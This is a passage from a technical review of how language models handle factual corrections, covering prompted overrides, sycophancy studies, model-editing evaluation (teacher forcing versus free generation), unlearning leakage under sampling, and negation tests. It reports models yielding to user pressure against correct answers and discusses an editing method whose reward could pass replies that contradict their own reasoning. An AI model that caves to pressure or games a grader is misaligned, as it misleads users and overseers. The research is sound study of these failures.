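A prompt that contains a document followed by a question naturally reads as a request for the document's answer. Jeripity Venkata tested this by changing only the instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer only 6 to 12% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. Most of these models therefore still had the original answer, and one instruction was enough to recover it.

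In another condition, the model first answered from memory and then read "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence. Claude adopted the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the most famous third of the subjects, both rates were about 71%. (The paper's discussion section gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on famous facts, but its results section gives that figure for obscure ones.) Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model tends to keep an answer it has already given, especially when it learned the fact well. However, this prompt also warns of a disagreement, which the single-sentence prompt did not, so the warning may account for some of the drop. Without any document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly, so it probably had little knowledge to override for many obscure items.

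Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, whose later version adds GPT-5.2, built a more thorough test of the same idea. They first looked for questions on which a model gave one answer consistently across several wordings and rejected the alternative. Then they showed it a passage that agreed with this answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. If the model thinks a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party. The model had to do one of several tasks with the passage:

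- Copy out the sentence that answers the question. Contradictions made little difference here.
- Answer from the passage alone. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it knew. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on implausible passages.
- Answer from its own knowledge and disregard the passage. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible.
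- Report both answers and explain the disagreement. Contradictions hurt here too.

So GPT-5.2 used memory when it should have used the text, and the text when it should have used memory. The 33.7% seems hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which almost always recovered its own answer in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The materials probably explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real sources that disagree, on questions with more than one acceptable answer. Jeripity Venkata used a randomly chosen name in a single sentence and warned the model about errors.

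Sun and colleagues also compared adding an explanation to a contradicting passage with repeating the passage until it was equally long. Repetition increased reliance on the text about as much as the explanation did, although it adds no evidence.

Their results affect how researchers grade such experiments. When marking answers against a key, GPT-4o agreed less with human graders than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, in a sample of 50). According to one passage, toothache can be treated at home with sandpaper and motor oil, and the answer key was "yes". GPT-4o marked an answer that matched the passage wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grading model that has learned the original fact may similarly mark a successful correction as a failure.

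Prompts often contain text supporting both the original answer and the correction. Xie and colleagues found that models shown one passage for each answer tended to keep the original. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar bias in systems that read many passages. When the researchers altered only some of the passages, the systems favored the original answer, and even with all of them altered, 2 to 15% of answers still came from memory. The same conflict arises when an edited model reads a text that states the old fact, a case covered below in the discussion of rewording.

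### Several corrections at once

Related experiments suggest that corrections can interfere with one another when a user gives several in one prompt, but few studies appear to have tested this directly.

One risk is that correcting one fact also changes the model's answers about others. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a prompt that places Japan in Africa makes a model more likely to place Greece in Africa too. The true statement that Japan is in Asia has a similar but weaker effect. This may be why simply stating a new fact in the prompt changed the answer for nearly half of the neighbors in the CounterFact results above. If a prompt contains several false statements, each could affect the model's answers about the others.

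Surrounding facts can also weaken a correction. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a list of true statements about other countries' capitals between a false statement about one country's capital and the question. As the list grew, Pythia models of almost every size gave the false capital less often. The true statements may make the model more likely to follow the pattern of a real list of capitals, or they may just add more names for it to mix up.

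*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing many changed facts in one text. The researchers replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of Wikipedia articles with invented ones, then asked questions that required reasoning from the text. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose to about half, then partly recovered. Half-changed documents seem to be harder than wholly changed ones, perhaps because the remaining familiar names lead the model to recall facts that no longer fit. When the researchers replaced all the items, only 1 to 3% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions were the original facts, so most errors were not simply recalled facts. But inventing names in an article is different from correcting what a model knows. A proper test would give a model each correction alone, then all of them together, and compare its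 answers.

### Updating on evidence and yielding to pressure

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, it may have learned something or simply given in. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for excessive agreement with the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of answer flip so that researchers can measure them separately. Let y* be the true answer to a question, y₀ the model's first answer and y₁ its answer after a message from the user.

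*Unsupported yielding* means giving up a correct answer under pressure:

R(yield) = number with y₀ = y* and y₁ ≠ y* after pressure / number with y₀ = y*

*Rational updating* means correcting a wrong answer after reading evidence:

R(update) = number with y₀ ≠ y* and y₁ = y* after evidence / number with y₀ ≠ y*

The pressure message was "I think the answer is...", completed with a wrong answer and followed by "Are you sure?" The evidence was a reference note supporting the true answer. In another condition, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The table gives rates in percent, averaged over four datasets.

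| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on the note | Updates on the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Teaching Llama-3.1 to resist pressure lowered its yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points, but also lowered its updating by about 50. Teaching it to update on evidence raised its updating on a mathematics dataset by 15 points, but also raised its yielding by 12. Training on both goals at once failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

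These definitions omit the case that matters most for research on corrections. In them, evidence always supports the truth and pressure always opposes it, but in a typical experiment the model's original answer is right and it is given evidence for a falsehood. Switching answers would then be neither a rational update nor unsupported yielding. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, avoid this problem by judging an update on the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is true. By that standard, a model that accepts a well-sourced false correction can be reasonable.

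Shapira and colleagues argue that deferring to a user's false claim is part of a general tendency to revise answers in light of the prompt. They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions with a claim endorsing a wrong option, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They adopted a source's answer more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's option. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

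That last result is weaker evidence against approval-seeking than it looks. Both versions of the prompt told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any tendency to please the user. A habit learned by pleasing users in training might also persist when no user is watching. Models also followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party.

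There is better evidence that the two behaviors are connected inside the network. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, then set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also became less responsive to experts and reference works, even when these would have corrected a mistake. The researchers then searched for 1,000 weights that supported updating on reliable sources, and about a third were the same as in the first set. Repeating the search for sycophancy weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the two mechanisms are related but not identical.

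The link also appears in whole models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and 27% when a credible source made it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. The suggestion was correct on half of the questions, so Opus's lower rates don't by themselves make it the better model. A corrected model that withstands every objection may likewise be resisting good and bad objections alike, so a test should offer it good evidence as well as pressure.

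### Retraction and momentary belief

Sometimes a model contradicts what it learned in training even without any outside text. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name a politician born in New York City. One model answered "Hillary Clinton", although in a separate conversation it correctly stated that she was born elsewhere. They let the models continue writing after such answers and checked whether they retracted them. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset.

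To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated questions to separate correct from incorrect answers, then applied it to the hidden state just after the model's answer. The probe was poor at identifying which of these answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. The models mostly retracted the answers that the probe classified as false and kept the rest. Yang and Jia interpret the probe's output as the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the knowledge it shows when asked directly.

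They then changed this internal state to see whether the behavior would follow. They subtracted the average hidden state for incorrect answers, h⁻, from the average for correct ones, h⁺, and added or subtracted the result at the last token of the answer:

h(new) = h ± α(h⁺ − h⁻)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model use the representation when generating text. The direction does less well on accuracy, since the models should have known which of these answers were wrong. It could therefore also represent a commitment to the answer just given. Yang and Jia checked that it was not simply uncertainty, which predicted retraction much less well.

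Their distinction suggests that a correction in the prompt might change what the model treats as true while it writes, without changing the stored fact. Yang and Jia did not test corrections, but a similar probe could show whether the model treats "English" as true after reading the new fact about Darrieux, or only as the answer the user wants.

### Can an override end with the conversation?

The definition of genuine override above concerns how a model treats a correction and sets no minimum duration. Someone who learns a fact in the morning and forgets it by evening still believed it at noon. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities depend partly on the reasoning in a particular conversation, which suggests that some of its beliefs are already specific to that conversation. A developer who needs the correction to last can put the same text at the start of every conversation.

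The objection is that a correction in the prompt should be compared with knowledge from pretraining, which is available in every conversation without a reminder. A fact in the prompt is also easier to set aside. When Jeripity Venkata told Claude to use its own knowledge, with the false document still in view, it gave its original answer about 92% of the time, so it could evidently distinguish what it had read from what it had learned in training. But people can also report what they would have said before reading this morning's paper, and this doesn't show that they disbelieve the paper. Ordinary knowledge isn't robust either, since the same model abandoned it in response to a single sentence in 99% of cases.

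So a prompted correction may still be a genuine override even though it lasts only as long as the prompt. The more serious doubt is whether the model takes the text as true or only as the material it is supposed to answer from. Most of these experiments cannot settle this, because they test whether the model can give the fact that the prompt has just stated. A better test would be to request a truthful answer without naming a source, or to set a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it, such as planning the interview with Darrieux. Slocum and colleagues ran tests of this kind on both prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents, and the discussion of that training below covers the comparison.

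## Free generation, sampling and scoring

Test results depend partly on how researchers get an answer from the model and how they score it. The same edited model can score close to 100% under one procedure and close to zero under another.

In normal use, a model writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written. This is *free generation*. *Teacher forcing* replaces the model's own earlier tokens with the correct ones. If x is the question and y* is the target answer, the two procedures choose token number j like this:

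- Free generation: the most probable token given x and the model's own tokens ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁
- Teacher forcing: the most probable token given x and the target's tokens y*₁ … y*ⱼ₋₁

Teacher forcing is a standard way to train language models. It also takes little compute, because the model predicts every token of the answer in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains.

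Yang and colleagues show what it can hide by asking who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the edited model still credits Beyoncé, who made the song famous.

| What the model reads after the question | Its prediction | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC | No |
| BC | Jean | Jean | Yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | No |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | Yes |
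| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | Yes |

Under teacher forcing, the model scores 3/5 for "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad". In free generation, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores 0. Teacher forcing tests whether the model can continue the target answer when given its beginning, and a model that has only seen the two names together can do that. When the target is a single token, as "English" may be for Danielle Darrieux, no earlier target tokens can reveal the answer, so teacher forcing helps only by stopping the model after one token.

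### What separates the two evaluations

Yang and colleagues call their alternative WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"). It differs from the older procedure in four ways:

- *Input.* The older procedure asks the bare question, worded exactly as in the edit. WILD puts a task instruction in front of it.
- *Generation.* WILD uses free generation instead of teacher forcing.
- *Cut-off.* The older procedure stops after as many tokens as the target has. WILD lets the model continue until it produces a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line.
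- *Metric.* The older procedure gives credit for each matching token. In WILD, another language model (GPT-4o-mini) marks the whole answer right or wrong.

To separate these effects, the researchers varied one setting at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions. Each row keeps the changes above it, so comparing successive rows shows how much each change worsens the results. The figures are percentages.

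| Procedure | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Use free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Mark right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

In this sequence, natural stopping lowers scores more than free generation does for every editor except GRACE. The difference is larger without the instruction, where free generation left the fine-tuned models at 100% and natural stopping then cut them to 20.2%. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem. That is fair if the cut-off counts as part of teacher forcing, which fixes the answer's length as well as its earlier words. Partial credit has the smallest effect, at 3 to 11 points.

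Several kinds of error appear after the cut-off. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked about April Fools' Day, correctly began with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Neither model went back to its original answer. A low WILD score therefore shows that an edited model is unreliable, but doesn't measure how often the old belief survived.

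### The single-edit experiment

For their main experiment, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from three existing collections of questions with true answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrong, which left 10,000 to 13,000. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. They tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but MEND could not run on Llama-3-8b.

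The 38.5% average mentioned earlier for Llama-2-7b-chat covers a wide range: 61.1% for fine-tuning, 58.5% for ROME, 55.2% for MEMIT, 33.3% for MEND, 21.6% for WISE and 1.2% for GRACE. Under the older evaluation, the same six editors average 96.8% on the same questions, matching the figure from earlier work, so harder questions cannot explain the gap. Averaged over all three models, success also falls on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

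GRACE and WISE fall furthest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to models edited with either method adding false information after a correct answer. Their breakdown supports this explanation for WISE, which loses most of its remaining score when the model has to stop generating on its own. GRACE has already failed before that requirement is added.

GRACE's design suggests why. Its memory module stores the hidden state that the edited question produces at one layer, together with a replacement. It uses the replacement only when a new question produces a hidden state within a small radius of the stored one. An instruction in front of the question apparently moves the hidden state outside that radius, so the unedited model answers. GRACE's score of 41.2% under teacher forcing may have little to do with the edit, since the unedited model already scored 37% on ZsRE in Suresh and Hariharan's study.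 The model edited with GRACE therefore probably goes back to its original answer, unlike the model that repeated Röntgen's name, and GRACE is the clearest case of surface compliance in this experiment.

### Evaluation since 2025

Evaluation practice has only partly changed. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows the WILD procedure for everything except one table of results, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure. But in April 2026, Gu and colleagues still described teacher forcing as widely used in editing research.

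Some evaluations use free generation but limit the length of the output. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) presents an editor that builds on GRACE's design and tests it this way. The output has as many tokens as the target, and the score is the share of tokens that match. This procedure would catch the Beyoncé error, since "Beyoncé is the writer" does not match the target at any position. It would give full marks to "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", because the output would end after "April 1st". In the *HoReN* tests, GRACE scores 0.99 out of 1 on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues measured 3.6% for GRACE on the same dataset with a closely related model.

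Gu and colleagues argue that a language model acting as a judge is biased when it compares a long reply with a short editing target, and they note that most targets have fewer than five tokens. Exact matching avoids this bias but rejects synonyms. A judge also needs a rule for replies that contain both the original and the edited answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5, and its example of a 0 is a reply that states the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from the original knowledge.

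When a model reasons before it answers, teacher forcing can count an edit as a success even though the model's own reasoning contradicts it. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports this for a model edited to identify a picture of a library in Mexico City as Brasenose College, Oxford. The study therefore counts an edit as a success only if the final answer matches the target and a judge confirms that the reasoning relies on the edited fact.

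### Training a model to pass

In *EtCon* (2026, first released in December 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues respond to these findings with a different editing method, Edit-then-Consolidate. They argue that ordinary editing methods train a model to continue from correct earlier words, although in use it has to continue from words it generated itself. Their method adds a second training stage to address this mismatch.

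The first stage fine-tunes a few MLP layers. The model writes a chain of reasoning for the question, and the researchers add the target answer to it to form the training text. To limit damage, training stops raising a token's probability once it is 60% higher than before the edit.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight full replies to each question, and each reply i earns a reward:

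R = 0.7 · accuracy + 0.05 · format + 0.15 · cleanliness + 0.1 · consistency

Each component is 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the target answer, cleanliness penalizes extra material, and consistency requires the reasoning to agree with the answer. Training then makes replies more probable if they beat the average for that question:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of R over the eight replies

Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a thousand successive edits, using free generation, natural stopping and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model gave the target answer to 73.5% of the edited questions on ZsRE, 67.1% on CounterFact and 70.7% on QAEdit. The best competing editors reached 18.7%, 61.0% and 34.1%. The second stage trains on the edited questions, so a fairer measure is the results for reworded questions, which were 63.1%, 53.4% and 62.7%.

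Almost all of the visible success comes from the second stage. After the first stage alone, the model gave the target answer on only 3.3% of CounterFact questions. But the second stage does little for an unedited model, raising its ZsRE score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model sometimes produces it, and the first stage presumably makes the target just likely enough to appear among the eight replies.

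This method fixes the mismatch between training and use, but it also trains the model on something very close to the test. The danger appeared when the researchers removed parts of the reward. One edit was meant to make the footballer and coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United States. Without the consistency reward, a model reasoned at length that he was Portuguese, answered "United States of America", and then corrected itself to Portugal in the same answer. Without the cleanliness reward, it answered "United States of America, Portugal".

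Both replies are wrong under the judge's instructions. But the judge is instructed to grade the last marked answer, so a model that concluded "Portugal" in its reasoning and then wrote only "United States" as its answer should pass. Such a reply would also receive a reward of 0.9 out of 1, since consistency counts for only a tenth. The results don't show how often this happened with the full reward. *CRANE*'s stricter criterion, which also covers the reasoning, would be a useful test of Edit-then-Consolidate.

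### What repeated sampling can reveal

Most of these evaluations use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token. Suppose that after an edit, the model gives "English" a probability of 90% and "French" 5%, with the remaining 5% spread over other words. Greedy decoding produces "English" every time. A deployed chatbot usually samples, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so one user in twenty would be told "French".

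If the original answer has probability p in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance of seeing "French" at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 samples. If 20 samples contain no "French", we can rule out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

These numbers depend on two settings. *Temperature*, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution:

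pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, the probability of "French" falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and its chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples falls from 64% to 6%. The other setting, *top-p*, limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With a top-p of 0.8, only "English" can be sampled, so "French" never appears, however many samples the researcher draws.

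Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect in *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If a reply either leaks the fact or doesn't, and c out of n sampled replies leak it, the estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen replies contain no leaks. The researchers drew 200 replies per question.

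One of their benchmarks, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors. The researchers fine-tune a model on these authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The table shows leak@k in percent for a model with one billion parameters, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples from the model and trains it against the replies that leak.

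| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

In the last row, a model that never saw the TOFU facts still "leaks" them on 62.2% of questions given 128 attempts, evidently through lucky guesses or lenient scoring. This makes it hard to accept, for TOFU as a whole, Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. NPO's rate is 12 points higher than that model's, which suggests that some of the knowledge remains, but BLUR-NPO's is lower. A sampled "French" for Darrieux could also be a guess.

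Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of samples, even at a temperature of 1. The researchers report that once sampling happens to produce the first token of the forgotten answer, the model assigns much higher probability to the rest. The same mechanism inflates scores under teacher forcing, but here the first token comes from chance and leads back to the old answer.

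### From unlearning to corrected facts

The Leak@k method applies to corrections, but its percentages do not carry over. Unlearning makes an answer less likely, often without supplying a replacement, whereas a correction makes a specific new answer more likely and so leaves less probability for the old one. The facts also differ. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that models learn the TOFU facts through fine-tuning shortly before the experiment, and that such facts are easier to control than knowledge from pretraining. Corrections usually contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

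The closest direct evidence on edited models suggests that sampling rarely recovers the original answer, at least at the start of a response. In an example from *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), ROME changes an answer from "Microsoft" to "Apple". The edit reduced the probability of "Microsoft" from 25.8% to less than 0.1% and raised that of "Apple" to 99.2%. At that probability, the chance that at least one sampled answer begins with "Microsoft" would be under 2% for 20 samples and under about 12% for 128.

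The same study found that the model gave edited answers probabilities above 99%, compared with around 60% for facts it already knew. But the edited answers were more fragile. After one and a half passes of further training on other text, "Apple" was no longer among the three most probable tokens, while facts from pretraining survived such training better. The original answers usually did not return either, so the later training seems to have destroyed the edit without restoring the old fact.

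These probabilities cover only the first token of the answer. A model can begin with "Apple" and retract it two sentences later, as in the replies that scored 0 above. No published study appears to have sampled many full replies from edited models and counted how often the original answer returns.

Even that count would need a comparison with the model's ordinary knowledge, which also varies from sample to sample. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws eight replies per question to separate facts that a model gets right at least once from those it gets right every time. *MSQA* (2026) draws up to 32 replies to questions about many cultures and finds a wide gap between the best and worst replies. After a correction, the best reply shows whether the model can give the new answer at all, and the worst shows whether it can still give the old one. A single "French" in 20 replies counts against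 a genuine override only if the model contradicts its ordinary facts less often than that.

Sampling can also miss an answer that the model still has. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions for which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Similarly, an edited model might still rank "French" above other answers even if "French" never appears in its samples.

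Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, offer a way to measure how stable ordinary facts are. They took 1,000 questions per dataset that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding, then asked each one ten times at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. A fact's *breaking temperature*, t, is the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct. They combined it with H, the model's initial uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, in a robustness score. In its simplest version, this is

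f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1), rescaled to (f + 1) / (f + 2)

A fact with an uncertainty of 0.1 that breaks at a temperature of 1 has f = 1.75 and a final score of 0.73. Averages for the five models ranged from 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B. The small Llama models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose, although they had answered all of these questions correctly at the start. Initial uncertainty predicted the breaking temperature only weakly, so a confident greedy answer may still change at higher temperatures.

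Fastowski and colleagues' method would suit edited models, which they did not test. If a model began to get an edited fact wrong at a much lower temperature than comparable unedited facts, the edited fact would be held less firmly, even if the model got all of them right under greedy decoding. The facts compared have to be of the same type, because numbers and places were more stable than people's names, perhaps because names take more tokens. The Darrieux edit should therefore be compared with facts the model has learned about other people's native languages.

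## The same fact asked in a different form

Users rarely ask for a fact in the exact words that an editor used to insert it, so researchers change the form of the question. They may simply paraphrase it, or they may negate it, turn it into a true-or-false statement, or offer the old and new answers side by side.

### Paraphrase

Edits mostly carry over to paraphrased questions. Gu and colleagues used free generation to test AlphaEdit and two newer editors: RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to learn how to change the weights, and UltraEdit, which needs no training. When they reworded the question, the share of target answers fell from 78.0% to 67.8% for AlphaEdit, from 72.5% to 64.8% for RLEdit and from 58.5% to 49.2% for UltraEdit.

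Models also get some ordinary facts wrong when a question is reworded. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to answer wrongly. On a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase made Llama-3.1-8B fail on 24 to 35% of the questions it had answered correctly, depending on the version of the paraphraser. GPT-5 failed on about 10%. With five paraphrases per question, at least one caused an error on 57 to 71% of Llama's questions and about a quarter of GPT-5's. These paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for the editors. But an edit that fails on some paraphrases may still be as firmly held as ordinary knowledge.

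A high paraphrase score is also weaker evidence than it seems. CounterFact's paraphrase for Darrieux, "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", still contains her name and must still be completed with a language. A locate-then-edit change takes effect wherever the model processes the name. A model that had only learned to write "English" after any mention of Darrieux would pass this test. It would also pass the specificity test, because the neighbors have other names. None of the three standard tests includes a prompt about Darrieux for which "English" would be the wrong answer.

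*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that edits consistently raise a model's uncertainty when researchers vary the meaning of the prompt in structured ways. It also finds that current tests overestimate the reliability of even a single edit.

### Negation

The easiest way to make "English" the wrong answer is to add the word "not". Liu and colleagues did this to test their hypothesis that editing encourages shortcuts instead of a real grasp of the new fact. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which faint noise added to a photo of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. The attacker looks for a small change that produces the desired label, whether or not the change has anything to do with gibbons. Similarly, an editor looks for a small change to the weights that makes "English" follow "Darrieux".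 Its objective includes no case in which "English" would be wrong, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit links the name to the word and that the words in between have little effect.

They made each edit in two forms, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and tested each with a positive and a negated query. They used nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of queries on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced exactly the target, as a range over the nine methods. The score should be high when the edit and the query match and low when only one contains "not".

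| Dataset | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 96–98 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 94–96 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 77–96 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 59–74 | 34–56 |

On CounterFact, a model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue will usually also complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were similar, although many of the edits worked less well on that model to begin with.

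Wiki-Counterfact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. Adding "not" to its queries left the target in only 4 to 8% of answers on Llama and 2 to 15% on Qwen. They don't explain why. They also report the usual comparison of two probabilities, in which the target was still more likely than the original answer on 76 to 81% of these queries on Llama. So on many of them Llama apparently wrote neither answer, which is a success under the stricter score.

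### Do unedited models understand "not"?

These results are evidence of a shortcut only if models handle negation correctly for facts they learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues did not test the unedited models on the negated queries, but later work provides an approximate baseline.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that unedited models answered correctly and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name a city other than Madrid. Depending on the model, 37 to 71% of the answers stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the table, did worst. It repeated its answer on 57% of the factual questions from PopQA and 87% of those from RippleEdits, a dataset built for research on knowledge editing. More recent models still often make this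 mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer on 34% of the PopQA questions and 49% of the RippleEdits questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 45% and 56%.

Most of the edited models' failure rates in the table lie between Llama's 57% and 87%. The comparison is rough, because Yoon and colleagues asked questions, while Liu and colleagues used unfinished sentences about different facts. But it still greatly weakens the argument, because an edited model that says "English" after "is not" may be treating the new fact just as it treats the old ones.

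Other work supports this. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the base model Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of positive prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones. For example, it would complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tested the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's accuracy in judging whether an answer was made up fell from 76.5% to 55.3% when the answer contained an added "not". Guessing would give about 50%.

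Transformer architecture helps explain these failures. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". This holds for both edited and ordinary facts, and any effect of "not" has to come later. Yoon and colleagues traced that effect in Gemma 3-12B and three other models. The negation first affects the words that specify the type of answer ("the capital of"), which then affect the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" then do so more weakly, heads that supply the type of answer (a city) become stronger, and certain MLP neurons promote a stock alternative such as "Paris". The model suppresses the original answer but does not use it to work out what to exclude. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. The more confident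 the models were in an answer, the more often they repeated it when the prompt was negated.

Models tend to give edited answers very high probabilities. In the retention study described above, these were much higher than the probabilities of facts learned in training. A model may therefore keep giving the edited answer after "not" is added to the prompt just because that answer's probability is so high. Edited facts would still differ from ordinary knowledge, but less fundamentally than if the edit had only created a meaningless link between a name and a word. Researchers could test this by comparing edited facts with facts learned in training that have equally high probabilities.

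A similar reply applies to the negated edits. Here the editor has to make "English" the likely next word after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model tends to produce the same word with or without "not", the easiest way to do this is to associate Darrieux with English, and the positive query will then return "English" as well. Whatever the cause, someone who uses one of these editors to negate a claim will usually end up with a model that outputs the claim as true.

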